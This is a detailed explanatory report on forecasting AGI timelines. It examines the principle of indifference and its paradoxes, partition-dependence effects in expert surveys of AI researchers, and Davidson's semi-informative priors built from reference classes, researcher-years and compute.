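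Jaynes admitted that the method fails on another old puzzle, in which someone knows only that a mixture of water and wine is at least half wine. The puzzle leaves so much open that no distribution can satisfy all its symmetries. Norton proves that this is a general danger. Suppose we know only that a quantity x lies between 0 and 1. Relabelling x as 1 − x leaves the problem looking the same, so the probability that x is below 0.2 must equal the probability that it is above 0.8. Relabelling x as 1 − √(2x − x²) does too, and it turns 0.2 into 0.4, so the probability that x is below 0.2 must also equal the probability that it is above 0.4. Both can hold only if x has no chance of lying between 0.4 and 0.8. Repeating the argument from other starting points leaves no probability anywhere.

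The AGI example has the same problem. If the unit of compute shouldn't matter, the forecaster must spread probability evenly over the logarithm of compute. If the calendar's starting year shouldn't matter, the forecaster must spread it evenly over years. Both requirements seem reasonable, and they agree as long as compute grows at a constant rate, because a shift of one year then multiplies compute by a fixed factor. Once growth slows, one requirement gives 67% and the other 33%.

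### Jeffreys's rule and maximum entropy

The requirement about units has a longer history. Harold Jeffreys proposed that the prior density for a positive quantity x of unknown size should be proportional to 1/x, which spreads probability evenly over the logarithm of x. If the cubes' edges run from 0.5 to 2 cm, this prior gives a probability of 1/2 that an edge is at most 1 cm, whether the forecaster starts from length, face area or volume.

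But the cube factory as van Fraassen described it has no lower limit. There are infinitely many orders of magnitude between 0 and 2 cm, so the probabilities can't add up to 100%. Any lower limit has to come from knowledge of the factory, and it affects the answer. With a limit of 0.25 cm, the probability is 2/3.

Norton also questions the derivation. Jaynes imagined two people who measure the same time in different units and claimed that they must have the same prior because they are equally ignorant. Norton replies that they are not in the same position, because if one uses minutes and the other seconds, both know that the reading in minutes will be a sixtieth of the reading in seconds. The claim that this knowledge doesn't matter is plausible, but it goes beyond pure symmetry.

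For dates, the rule also needs a starting point. Suppose the forecaster in the AGI example spreads probability evenly over the logarithm of the time spent on AI research. The chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is 37% if the count starts in 1956, and 47% if it starts in 2012, when the current boom in neural networks began.

Maximum entropy, which Jaynes also championed, is a rule for choosing the most spread-out distribution that fits what is known. It gives each face of a die a probability of 1/6 if nothing else is known about the die. For a continuous quantity, the result depends on the variable used to measure the spread. Someone who knows only the range gets an even spread over edge length if they use edge length, or over volume if they use volume. Each of the three AGI forecasts above has maximum entropy in its own variable.

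The rule is more useful when the forecaster can start from a well-established fact. For example, if the forecaster knows only the average waiting time, maximizing entropy over calendar time gives a constant hazard rate. But a forecaster who is ignorant about AGI doesn't know the average wait. Davidson finished the work on semi-informative priors more suspicious of priors that appeal to simplicity, symmetry or entropy, and recommends basing priors on a reference class where possible.

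### Whether the evidence is really symmetric

In 2010 the philosopher Roger White defended the principle by arguing that its critics had blamed the wrong premise. He used squares, but the same reasoning applies to the cubes. Suppose the evidence supports "0 to 1 cm" and "1 to 2 cm" equally, and also supports "0 to 1 cm³" and "1 to 2 cm³" equally. An edge of 0 to 1 cm means a volume of 0 to 1 cm³, and an edge of 1 to 2 cm means a volume of 1 to 8 cm³. The evidence must then support "1 to 2 cm³" exactly as well as "1 to 8 cm³", which is absurd because the larger range includes the smaller one as well as volumes from 2 to 8 cm³, which are also possible.

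This argument doesn't use probability or the principle of indifference, so giving up the principle wouldn't remove the absurdity. White concludes that at least one judgement of equal support must be mistaken, and that the evidence favours some of these possibilities over others even if nobody can see how.

White's argument may well save the principle, but it leaves the principle much harder to apply because it doesn't identify which judgement is mistaken. If a forecaster sees no reason to prefer one year to another, and no reason to prefer one order of magnitude of compute to another, the argument implies that at least one of these impressions is wrong but gives no way to tell which.

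White's argument also treats a lack of evidence favouring either possibility as equal support for both. Equal support is transitive, so if A has as much support as B, and B has as much as C, then A has as much as C. A lack of evidence favouring either possibility need not be transitive, because someone may be unable to rank A against B, or B against C, and still rank A above C. A critic who thinks ignorance is not transitive can stop White's argument before it reaches the absurd conclusion.

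### Giving up the single probability

Norton accepts the conclusion that White finds absurd. Norton holds that a person in complete ignorance has the same degree of belief in every proposition that could be true or false, including "1 to 2 cm³" and "1 to 8 cm³". The principle of indifference then needs no change, and the mistake was to assume that ignorance is a probability distribution. But these beliefs are useless for forecasting. Norton notes that they can't be added together and don't respond to Bayesian updating. A forecaster who held them could not add up the chances of AGI for each year from 2027 to 2036, and would not change them after seventy years without AGI.

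Imprecise probability is a less drastic alternative. The forecaster keeps a set of distributions and reports the range of probabilities they give. With the three spreads in the AGI example, the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 ranges from 0.5% to 67%. This range shows how little the forecaster knows, which none of the three figures does alone. Weatherson (2005), in *Should we respond to evil with indifference?*, gives a reason to favor this approach. He argues that people start out uncertain, and that becoming able to treat a proposition as a known risk is "a cognitive achievement", which indifference principles make far too easy.

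The range still depends on which distributions go into the set. A forecaster who left out raw compute would report 33% to 67%. One who included every possible distribution over the thirty years would report 0% to 100%, and no amount of ordinary evidence would narrow that range, because the set always contains distributions too extreme for the evidence to shift.

Wilcox (2019), in *An Argument for the Principle of Indifference*, objects to ranges as wide as "0% to 100%" because someone who always gave that answer couldn't express lower confidence in an outcome as the list of possible outcomes grows. The objection seems right for a lottery, where each ticket is less likely to win when there are more tickets. But unlike a lottery, the date of AGI doesn't come with a list of possibilities that everyone must use.

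### Averaging over the variables

Averaging the forecasts from different variables doesn't solve the problem, because weighting them equally applies indifference again, this time to a list of variables. That list is just as arbitrary as the other ways of dividing the possibilities. Equal weights on years, compute and the logarithm of compute give a 34% chance of AGI by the end of 2036, but adding the square root of compute as a fourth option lowers the average to 27%.

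Shackel considers averaging over every possible way of spreading the probability in the chord problem and argues that this starts a regress. The average requires a weighting of those ways. There is no natural weighting, and different choices give different answers.

Davidson averages anyway. The central forecast starts with 30% each on calendar years, researcher-years and compute, and 10% on AGI being impossible, and Davidson says these weights come from intuition. Averaging has an advantage over picking a single variable because evidence can change the weights. In the AGI example with three equally weighted variables, five years without AGI would cut the weight on the logarithm of compute from 33% to 21% and raise the weight on raw compute to 43%. But a forecaster would probably learn much more from how AI systems had improved over those five years.

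### What each variable assumes about progress

Davidson's treatment of research effort shows what a reason for choosing a variable looks like. It starts from a standard economic model in which the level of AI technology, A, improves at the rate

dA/dt = δ L A^φ

Here L is the number of AI researchers, δ is a constant, and φ describes how past progress affects new research. Earlier discoveries make researchers more productive if φ is positive and make new ideas harder to find if it is negative. As long as φ is less than 1, A is proportional to R^(1/(1 − φ)), where R is the total number of researcher-years so far. With φ = 0.5, for instance, a 1% increase in R raises A by about 2%.

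Davidson adds the assumption that every 1% improvement in the technology has the same unknown chance of producing AGI. The same then holds for every 1% increase in total researcher-years, so the logarithm of research effort is the right variable. If the number of researchers grows at a constant rate, this is equivalent to counting calendar years.

Counting each researcher-year equally would require believing either that φ is exactly 1, for which Davidson sees no empirical support, or that each fixed step in A, rather than each percentage step, has the same chance of producing AGI. It would also lead to strange forecasts, because after a thousand years of exponentially growing effort without success, a forecaster would be as confident as ever of success in the following year. Someone who knew nothing about economics or the history of research could not have given these reasons.

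The three spreads in the AGI example rest on beliefs of the same kind. An even spread over years makes a year in which compute grows fivefold no more likely to produce AGI than a year in which it grows by 30%. An even spread over the logarithm of compute makes the fivefold year about six times as likely to produce it, and time and researchers then matter only through compute. An even spread over raw compute puts almost a quarter of the probability on the final year, which makes sense only if AGI probably needs close to the largest amount of compute in the range.

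Norton holds that equal prior probabilities are legitimate only when "we know enough to be able to identify which is the right partition". For AGI, that means knowing what drives progress in AI. Anyone who expects a slowdown in compute after 2032 to delay AGI has already rejected spreading probability evenly over years, because of a belief about how AI improves.

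## How the wording of a question sways expert estimates

Partition dependence also affects people who have never heard of the principle of indifference. *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty* (Fox and Rottenstreich, 2003) reports an experiment in which some University of Chicago undergraduates judged how likely it was that Sunday would be hotter than every other day of the next week. Others judged how likely it was that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday. Both questions describe the same event, but the first suggests two possibilities (Sunday is the hottest day or it isn't) and the second suggests seven. The median answer was 30% for the first question and 15% for the second, just above one in seven.

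The 94 participants answered two similar questions, one about a lacrosse title and one about a share price. When the wording brought the whole list of possible outcomes to mind, 49% of answers equaled one divided by the number of outcomes on the list, compared with 19% under the yes-or-no wording.

Fox and Rottenstreich also tested whether the second wording simply makes any event sound less likely. They asked 42 people whether the warmest day would fall on a weekday. Splitting the probability equally gives 71% (5/7) with the seven-day wording and 50% with the yes-or-no wording. This time the average answer was higher with the seven-day wording, at 72% against 61%, though the medians hardly differed. In another experiment, 73 people read that a company would hire 10 of its 100 applicants, along with part of a reference for one of them. The median chance they gave her was 40% with the yes-or-no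 wording and 23% with the other, so the effect persisted even when people had some relevant information.

Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, repeated most of these experiments with 603 Americans online. They found a weaker effect for the weather, lacrosse and job questions. They found no consistent effect for the share-price question, or for a choice between $10 for certain and $50 if one company's shares rose more than any other's in the Dow Jones index. In the original experiment, 23% had taken that bet with one wording and 11% with the other. The evidence that wording changes people's choices about money is therefore weak.

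### Equal shares with too little adjustment

The effect also occurs when experts assign probabilities to ranges, as forecasts of dates usually require. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, asked members of the Decision Analysis Society, academics and practitioners who study how to make such judgements, to assign probabilities to ranges for the society's size in five years. Half of them saw "more than 1,000" as one of five ranges and gave it a median probability of 12%. The other half saw the same outcome split into four of the five ranges and gave those four a median total of 27%. *Partition Dependence in Decision Analysis, Resource Allocation, and Consumer Choice* (Fox, Bardolet and Lieb, 2005) reports these details.

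Fox and Clemen suggest that people start by giving every listed possibility the same probability, then adjust too little for what they know. An older explanation was that people overlook whatever a list leaves out. In 1978, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein asked people to judge the probabilities of different reasons a car might fail to start. When specific causes were removed from the list, "all other causes" gained less probability than the removed causes had held.

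Forgetfulness can't fully explain the effect, because it also occurs with possibilities that nobody would forget. Fox and Clemen asked about the chance that a business school other than Wharton would top the next *Business Week* ranking. Respondents gave this a higher probability when Harvard, Stanford and other obvious rivals each had their own line, but not when the rivals were named within a single option.

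Clemen and Ulu (2008), in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, model a stated probability as a mixture of the two influences. In simplified form:

stated probability = w × equal share + (1 − w) × underlying belief

Here w is the weight on equal shares. If two groups have the same underlying belief and the same w, we can calculate both from their answers to two different lists. For the decision analysts, the equal share rose from 20% to 80% and the stated probability rose by 15 points, so w is 15/60, or a quarter. The calculated underlying belief is 9%.

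### What expertise changes

Fox and Clemen also asked MBA students, who had already studied probability in their course, where two stock indices would finish the year. The students rated their knowledge of the American NASDAQ index at a median of 7 out of 10 and their knowledge of the Jakarta index at 0. Four ranges covered the possible values, and either one or three of them made up the outcome "4,000 or below".

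| Who judged what | One range | Several ranges | Weight on equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision analysts: more than 1,000 members | 12% | 27% | 25% |
| MBA students: NASDAQ at 4,000 or below | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| MBA students: Jakarta index at 4,000 or below | 25% | 75% | 100% |

The weights in the last column follow from the simplified formula and the median answers. For the Jakarta index, the median student gave equal shares.

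See, Fox and Rottenstreich (2006) directly varied how much participants knew by controlling what they saw. Participants watched objects flash on a screen, each in one of four shapes and one of two colours, and then estimated how often each shape and colour had appeared. Their estimates were biased towards 1/4 for shapes and 1/2 for colours. When other participants were shown the objects more slowly and more often, the bias shrank but did not disappear.

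So knowing the subject reduces the effect, but training in probability doesn't always prevent it. Suppose a survey about AGI offered the ranges "by 2030", "2031–2035", "2036–2040" and "after 2040". Splitting the probability equally among them would put 75% on AGI by 2040. If the ranges were "by 2040", "2041–2060", "2061–2080" and "after 2080", an equal split would put 25% on it. If respondents gave the equal split as much weight as the decision analysts did, switching lists would move the average answer by 12.5 percentage points. If they gave it as much weight as the students did for the NASDAQ, the average would move by 25 points.

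### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

AI researchers know the technology well but may not have thought much about dates. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023, about 15% of those they contacted. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than people.

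The survey described full human-level ability in two ways. One question, with 1,714 answers, was about high-level machine intelligence, which exists when unaided machines can "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The other, with 774 answers, was about full automation of labour, which exists when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both questions asked about feasibility, not adoption. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves to get the medians mentioned earlier, 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations.

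In all three surveys that asked both questions (2016, 2022 and 2023), the estimated date for machines doing every occupation was more than sixty years later than the date for machines beating people at every task. That order is odd if we take the definitions literally. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should be able to do every job, or be close to it.

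The format of the answers also mattered. For each milestone, half the respondents gave the number of years until its probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave its probability by fixed dates. For high-level machine intelligence, those dates were 10, 20 and 40 years ahead, according to AI Impacts, the research group that runs the survey. The 50% point was 17 years away in the first format and 34 years away in the second. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* cites these "huge framing effects" as a sign that most experts haven't thought much about forecasting AGI.

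### Whether partition dependence explains the gaps

The event is the same in both formats, so the gap between them is clearly an effect of wording, but the pull towards equal shares does not explain it. Dates 10, 20 and 40 years ahead divide the future into four periods, counting "later or never" as one. Equal shares would put 25% on each period, and so 50% on the first 20 years. If the researchers' underlying median was 17 years, this pull could have moved it to 20 years at most. For someone who counted "never" separately, equal shares across the five possibilities would put the median at about 30 years, still short of 34.

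Perhaps researchers actually expect much later dates, and asking them to name a year makes their answers earlier. Or people may be reluctant to state a high probability for any given date. The survey results are consistent with both explanations, and partition dependence might still have had a smaller effect in either direction.

The gap between tasks and occupations is harder to interpret because the events may actually differ. Someone could reasonably think that a job is more than its list of tasks. The questions also differed in other ways. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so anyone who expected a serious disruption had a reason to give a later date for occupations.

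The question about occupations also came at the end of a series in which respondents gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. This probably brought the hardest cases to mind, much as the explicit list in the car experiment drew attention to particular causes. But both questions divided the possible dates in the same way, so this isn't partition dependence in the strict sense. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap.

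Another part of the survey gives some reason to doubt the later date. Researchers estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they started working in it. Extending those rates gives a median of 19 more years, close to the 24 years for all tasks and far below the 93 years for all occupations. This is only a rough check because each answer covered a single area of AI.

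AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* reports that the figures for tasks, which give the earlier date, have received far more coverage than those for occupations. It argues that not publishing a single headline result leaves room for selective interpretation.

### Where opinion stood in 2026

A more recent expert panel began in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes its 339 experts, who spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first surveys. The panel also includes superforecasters, people with an unusually good record in forecasting tournaments.

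The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of the eighth round, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. In that round, AGI meant a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system may cost up to five times as much as the human labour, which is a looser limit than in the definition used elsewhere in this report.

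The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees or does so only after 2100, so it isn't the year by which experts think AGI is as likely as not. Multiplying the median answers gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. This puts the overall median closer to 2057, seven years later, without any change in the experts' views.

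Who answers a question can matter more than how it is worded. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that respondents to its forecasting survey for 2025 gave a median of 2030 for AI that beats humans at every cognitive task. Although that standard is demanding, their median is twenty years earlier than the panel's.

### Remedies

The most direct test for partition dependence is to give groups different lists of options and compare their answers. A dispute about the panel's first round shows why this is useful. In that round, panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and predicted what share of the panel would eventually choose each as the best match. The average expert predicted 23% for rapid and 28% for slow.

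*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a post on the EA Forum, objected that even the slow scenario included a lot of progress, such as AI able to handle about half of all eight-hour freelance programming jobs. Without an option close to stagnation, the list of scenarios might push answers upwards. An author of the panel's report replied that the phrase "best match" also covers slower outcomes and that the panel was testing the effects of framing. The critic answered, correctly, that using one version of a question cannot show how much its wording matters.

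The simplified formula gives a rough idea of how large the effect could be. If panellists put half their weight on equal shares, as the students did for the NASDAQ, a 23% answer for "rapid" among three options means an underlying belief of about 13%. Adding two slower scenarios would then cut the answer to 16%. The post also pointed out that a predicted share of votes isn't a probability, and the institute corrected its report in December 2025. The later question about AGI avoids this problem by asking for the probability of a majority.

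With two lists, a forecaster can also try to remove the bias. Clemen and Ulu derive a correction from their model and report preliminary evidence that it works. The decision analysts' answers of 12% and 27% average 19.5%, but the formula gives an underlying belief of 9%, lower than both. Averaging still pulls the answer up because it only replaces equal shares of 20% and 80% with an average share of 50%. The correction's weakness is that it assumes both groups put the same weight on equal shares.

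Another common suggestion is to use two formats. Grace and colleagues combined both in their published dates, so the 24 years behind the 2047 figure is a compromise between 17 and 34. This keeps the result from depending on one format, but there is no particular reason to think the truth lies between the two answers. The researchers showed each respondent only one format to avoid confusion. A survey that asked the same people both ways could show them the conflict and let them revise their answers, but researchers would still need to test whether the revised answers were any better.

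Probability estimates can depend on how a question divides up the possible outcomes, even when people give a range instead of a falsely precise number. In *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities*, Smithson and Segale asked for a lower and an upper probability and found that these answers also depended on the partition.

None of these methods can supply a belief that a respondent doesn't have. In the formula, an underlying belief has zero weight in the students' answers about the Jakarta index, so a correction has nothing to recover. Much the same may be true of some AI researchers who have never thought about dates.

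## Semi-informative priors built from reference classes

Someone with no opinion on when AGI will arrive may still know roughly how long other ambitious technologies took. Davidson designed the semi-informative prior to use that knowledge. It keeps the mathematics of Laplace's rule but replaces the rule's 50% chance of success in the first year with a much lower figure. That figure comes from reference classes, which are sets of past cases the forecaster treats as similar to AGI.

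### The four inputs

The forecaster chooses four things:

- the start time, which is the date from which failures count (usually 1956)
- the trial definition, such as a calendar year or a 1% rise in compute
- the first-trial probability, which expresses how hard AGI looked before anyone had tried to build it
- the number of virtual successes, which sets how slowly the forecaster gives up that first opinion as failures accumulate.

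Virtual successes are the imaginary successes mentioned earlier. If there are α of them and β imaginary failures, the estimated chance that the next trial succeeds, after n real failures, is α/(α + β + n). Dividing top and bottom by α gives

E(p) = 1/(γ + n/α)

where 1/γ is the first-trial probability, α/(α + β). Laplace's rule is the case with γ = 2 and α = 1.

Davidson's central choice for calendar years is γ = 300 and α = 1. At the end of 2020 there were 64 failures, so the chance of AGI in 2021 was 1/364. With α = 1, the chance of m more failures after n failures is (γ + n − 1)/(γ + n + m − 1). For the 16 years to the end of 2036, that is 363/379, so the chance of AGI is 4.2%. At the end of 2026, with 70 failures and ten years to go, the chance of no AGI by the end of 2036 is 369/379, so the chance of AGI is 2.6%. Almost all of the fall comes from the shorter wait, because six more failures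 are few compared with γ = 300.

| First-trial probability | AGI within 100 years of starting | AGI by 2036, from the end of 2020 | AGI by 2036, from the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 67% | 12% | 7.8% |
| 1/100 | 50% | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 25% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| 1/1,000 | 9% | 1.5% | 0.9% |
| 1/3,000 | 3% | 0.5% | 0.3% |

The number of virtual successes, α, matters much less. Davidson chose it by asking which updates seem reasonable. Someone who starts with a yearly chance of 1 in 100 and sees 50 years of failure would cut it to 1 in 600 with α = 0.1, to 1 in 150 with α = 1, and to 1 in 105 with α = 10. The first cut seems too large, because 50 failures are unsurprising when the yearly chance is 1 in 100, and the last seems too small. Davidson settled on a range from 0.5 to 1. Using 0.5 instead of 1 lowers the central forecast from 4.2% to 3.6%.

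The start time has a similarly small effect, unless the forecaster sets it in antiquity. Starting in 2000, when $1 billion could first buy roughly as much computing power as a human brain has, gives 4.8%. Starting in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have always tried to automate their work, gives 0.2%, but this counts a year in the Bronze Age the same as a year of modern research. Weighting each year by its population, economic growth or technological progress makes the seven millennia before 1956 equivalent to between 139 and 220 modern years, and gives a forecast of about 3%.

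Even a forecaster who started with Laplace's 50% would still give AGI a 5–7% chance by 2036 after accounting for the extra failures. The long record of failed attempts therefore cannot justify a forecast of 1%. Anyone who gave a figure that low in 2021 needed some other reason to think AGI was very hard.

### Four reference classes

The first-trial probability therefore does most of the work, and Davidson used four reference classes to limit it.

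Davidson considers technologies that a serious scientific field has explicitly tried to build the most informative reference class. Davidson lists 11 successes, with a median completion time of 75 years. Because the list leaves out failures, the conservative estimate is only a 25% chance of success in the first century, which implies a first-trial probability of about 1/300. An optimistic estimate of 50% in 50 years implies 1/50. Davidson thinks it unreasonable to go below 3% in a century, or 1/3,000.

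Another class is the transformative technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020. It checks a forecaster's consistency, since anyone who gave each of them a high chance would have to expect many breakthroughs. Davidson gets an upper limit of 1/100 by assuming ten such projects with fewer than 0.5 successes per decade between them. Assuming fewer than 0.25 successes lowers the limit to 1/300. Davidson thinks the class is highly relevant in principle but puts "very little stock" in the numbers.

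A few past developments have also transformed work and society. AGI can't be more likely in a given year than a transformative development of any kind. If there have been two such developments so far, and the chance of another is proportional to each year's technological progress, the first-trial probability should be below 1/130. Davidson finds this somewhat informative, though perhaps no past development had effects comparable to AGI's.

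Notable mathematical conjectures are the reference class with the best data. AI Impacts found that an unsolved conjecture had about a 1 in 170 chance of being settled in the next year. Davidson rates this class the least informative, because proving a conjecture is probably not much like building AGI.

Davidson calls all four arguments "fairly weak" and did not use a formula to combine them. His preferred range is 1/1,000 to 1/100, and his best guess is 1/300, "perhaps higher". He thinks others could reasonably move the numbers by a factor of three or more in either direction. A factor of three around 1/300 covers almost the whole preferred range, so the range is about as precise as the evidence allows.

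### Counting researchers and compute

Davidson's two other trial definitions account for how fast the field is growing. One defines a trial as a 1% increase in total researcher-years, and the other as a 1% increase in the compute used for the largest training run so far.

Each definition needs its own first-trial probability. For researcher-years, Davidson sets it so that a field growing at a typical rate gets the same forecast as before. The typical rate is 4.3% a year, the average growth of American research effort from 1930 to 2014. AI was growing at about 11%, judging by the number of peer-reviewed papers, so each year contained about two and a half times as many trials as it would in a typical field. The 64 years to 2020 count as about 159 failures and the next 16 years as about 40 trials, so the chance of AGI by 2036 is 1 − 458/498, or 8%.

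Faster growth adds both past failures and future trials, but the future trials have the larger effect. The extra failures lower the chance per trial by about a fifth, from 1/364 to 1/459, while the number of future trials rises 2.5-fold. Under Laplace's rule, the failures would largely determine the chance per trial, so faster growth at a constant rate would barely change the forecast.

Davidson estimates how much additional compute is equivalent to a given increase in research. Over seven years, better algorithms had cut the compute needed for a given score on ImageNet, an image-recognition test, by a factor of 44, or about five and a half halvings. Total researcher-years roughly doubled in that period, so one doubling of research seemed equivalent to about five doublings of compute. At that rate, a tenfold increase in compute counts the same as 11 calendar years in a typical field.

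The count begins with the compute that $1 could buy in 1956 and ends with OpenAI's language model GPT-3 in 2020, which used about 3 × 10²³ FLOP and cost $4.6 million. This increase of nearly 18 orders of magnitude counts as 193 years of failure to develop AGI. Davidson expected the price of compute to fall another hundredfold by 2036. If the largest training run costs $100 million by then, a conservative assumption, the additional compute is equivalent to 37 years and the chance of AGI by 2036 is 7%. If it costs $100 billion, an aggressive assumption, the additional compute is equivalent to 69 years and the chance is about 12%.

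| Trial definition | Low | Central | High | High, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more compute | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

Davidson's central 15% for compute is the average of four methods. The method above gives about 10%, and the other three borrow figures from biology. One assumes an even chance of AGI by the time a training run uses as much computation as a human brain performs in 30 years, about 10²⁴ FLOP, and gives 12%. Another assumes an even chance by 10⁴¹ FLOP, an estimate of all the computation in animals' nervous systems over the course of evolution. It starts counting only at 10²¹ FLOP, enough to run a brain-sized system for two weeks, so it has few failures to take into account and gives about 17%. The last method does not use Laplace's mathematics and gives 22%.

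### An even spread over orders of magnitude

Semi-informative priors have long tails, which makes them unsuitable for anyone who thinks some amount of compute would almost certainly be enough for AGI. Suppose a forecaster is sure that AGI needs at least 10²⁰ FLOP and 90% sure that it needs no more than 10⁴⁰. To leave only 10% of its probability above 10⁴⁰, a semi-informative prior with one virtual success has to put more than half below 10²³.

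A log-uniform prior avoids this. It is the even spread over the logarithm of compute described earlier, here with end points taken from biology. Davidson spreads 80% evenly between 10²¹ and 10⁴¹ FLOP and keeps 20% for amounts above that, so each of the 20 orders of magnitude gets 4%. GPT-3 had used up about two and a half of them without producing AGI, which leaves 90% of the original probability. With conservative spending, compute would grow by another 3.3 orders of magnitude by 2036:

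(3.3 × 4%)/90% ≈ 15%

With aggressive spending it would grow by 6.3, and the answer is about 28%, or 29% in Davidson's rounding.

Under this prior, each order of magnitude of compute that fails to produce AGI makes success in the next more likely. The chance of AGI in the first order of magnitude is 4%, but if compute reaches 10⁴⁰ FLOP without it, the chance in the next is 4/24, or 17%. That is sensible only if there is a reason to set the upper limit at 10⁴¹ FLOP. Moving the limit to 10³⁵ FLOP, with 20% still kept for larger amounts, would also raise the conservative near-term forecast from 15% to 22%.

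### Weighting the rules

Davidson combines the rules by giving each an initial weight and then updating the weights on the failure to build AGI. For example, suppose two calendar-year rules start with equal weights and have first-trial probabilities of 1/100 and 1/1,000. The first gave a 61% chance of reaching the end of 2020 without AGI, and the second gave 94%. The update changes their weights to 39% and 61%, and the combined probability of AGI by 2036 is then 4.4%, compared with 5.2% without the update.

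The update is necessary, although Davidson at first thought it was optional. Suppose a button either makes a sound on half of all presses or never does, and someone gives each theory 50%. If they never revise these weights, they will give each press a 25% chance of making a sound, which implies a 58% chance of at least one sound in three presses. But they also believe there is a 50% chance that the button will never make a sound, so the chance of hearing one can't be more than 50%.

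Rules that made early success likely lose the most weight. In one of Davidson's tests, an optimistic compute rule starts with the same weight as the central calendar-year rule. By 2020 its share has fallen to 23%, which lowers the combined forecast from 13% to 8.3%. When the central rule is instead paired with one that starts counting at 10²¹ FLOP, that rule's share rises to 55% because it has hardly been tested. A late start time therefore limits how much the evidence can lower a high forecast, so the forecaster should have a good independent reason for choosing one.

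| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability (calendar year) | 1/1,000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Start time | 1956 | mostly 1956 | mostly 2000 or later |
| Initial weight on calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Initial weight on researcher-years | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Initial weight on compute | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Initial weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| AGI by 2036, from the end of 2020 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
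| AGI by 2100, from the end of 2020 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

A low first-trial probability also makes the weight on AGI being impossible grow more slowly than it does under Laplace's rule. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, an initial weight of 20% had grown only to 23% by 2020, because the lack of AGI was unsurprising whether or not AGI was possible.

Davidson also calculated that the central forecast falls from 8.0% to 4.6% for someone who was sure in 2021 that AGI would not arrive before the end of 2025. With the same inputs, it would be slightly lower again at the end of 2026.

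### AGI as several unsolved parts

The conjunctive model is one of Davidson's versions in which AGI requires several achievements. It gives each achievement, such as planning or memory, its own semi-informative prior, assumes that the achievements are independent, and multiplies their probabilities.

Suppose there are two parts. To keep the chance of AGI in the first century at 25%, each part needs a 50% chance, and so a first-trial probability of 1/100 instead of 1/300. The chance that both would be finished by the end of 2020 was 0.393², or 15.4%, and by the end of 2036 it is 0.447², or 20.0%. Given that AGI had not arrived by 2020, the chance by 2036 is

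(20.0% − 15.4%)/(100% − 15.4%) = 5.4%

which is higher than the 4.2% from the simple model. With 100 parts it is 6.9%. The chance over the whole century is the same as before, but more of it falls in the later years.

The 5.4% is a weighted average over two situations that the forecaster can't tell apart. The model gives a 56% probability that one part was already finished in 2020, in which case the chance of AGI by 2036 was 8.9%. It gives a 44% probability that neither was, in which case the chance was 0.8%, about one eleventh as high.

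The model can also give a very low forecast if one assumes that AGI has a hundred independent parts and is unlikely even within 500 years. Davidson thinks it unreasonable to be confident of this, given how often scientific fields have succeeded, but allows for it by putting more weight on AGI being impossible.

### Which assumptions have aged

Davidson's conservative assumption was that the most expensive training run in 2036 would cost $100 million. About two years later, in April 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that training GPT-4 had cost more than that. Davidson's central forecast assumes that spending reaches $1 billion by 2036 and stays constant afterwards. This also now looks much too low, because spending rose more than twentyfold from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and one more tenfold rise would reach $1 billion. That leaves the "aggressive" assumption of $100 billion as the most plausible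 of the three.

Future growth in spending raises the forecast, but compute that companies have already used without producing AGI lowers it, because that compute counts as failure. Suppose the largest training run had reached 10²⁷ FLOP by the end of 2026, and that compute still reaches the aggressive level for 2036, about 6.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The method based on research and hardware then gives a 5.5% chance of AGI by 2036, down from about 12% as seen from 2020. The log-uniform prior gives 15%, down from 28%. Both fall because much of the growth that made the 2021 forecasts high would already have happened without producing AGI.

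The assumption about researchers was uncertain from the start. Davidson's sources put the field's growth at 3% to 21% a year, depending on whether they counted papers, authors or conference attendance. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, those rates give probabilities of 3.2% and 11% for AGI by 2036.

### Whether reference classes only move the arbitrary choice

Reference classes seem to be as arbitrary as partitions, since AGI belongs to many classes and there is no mathematical rule for choosing among them. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an explainer of the framework, says that the choice of classes makes "a really big difference to the final conclusions". Davidson selected these four because they yielded usable limits. Reviewers proposed others, including hard business problems and ancient ambitions such as immortality, teleportation and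 turning lead into gold. A forecaster who relied on the ancient ambitions would assign a far lower first-trial probability.

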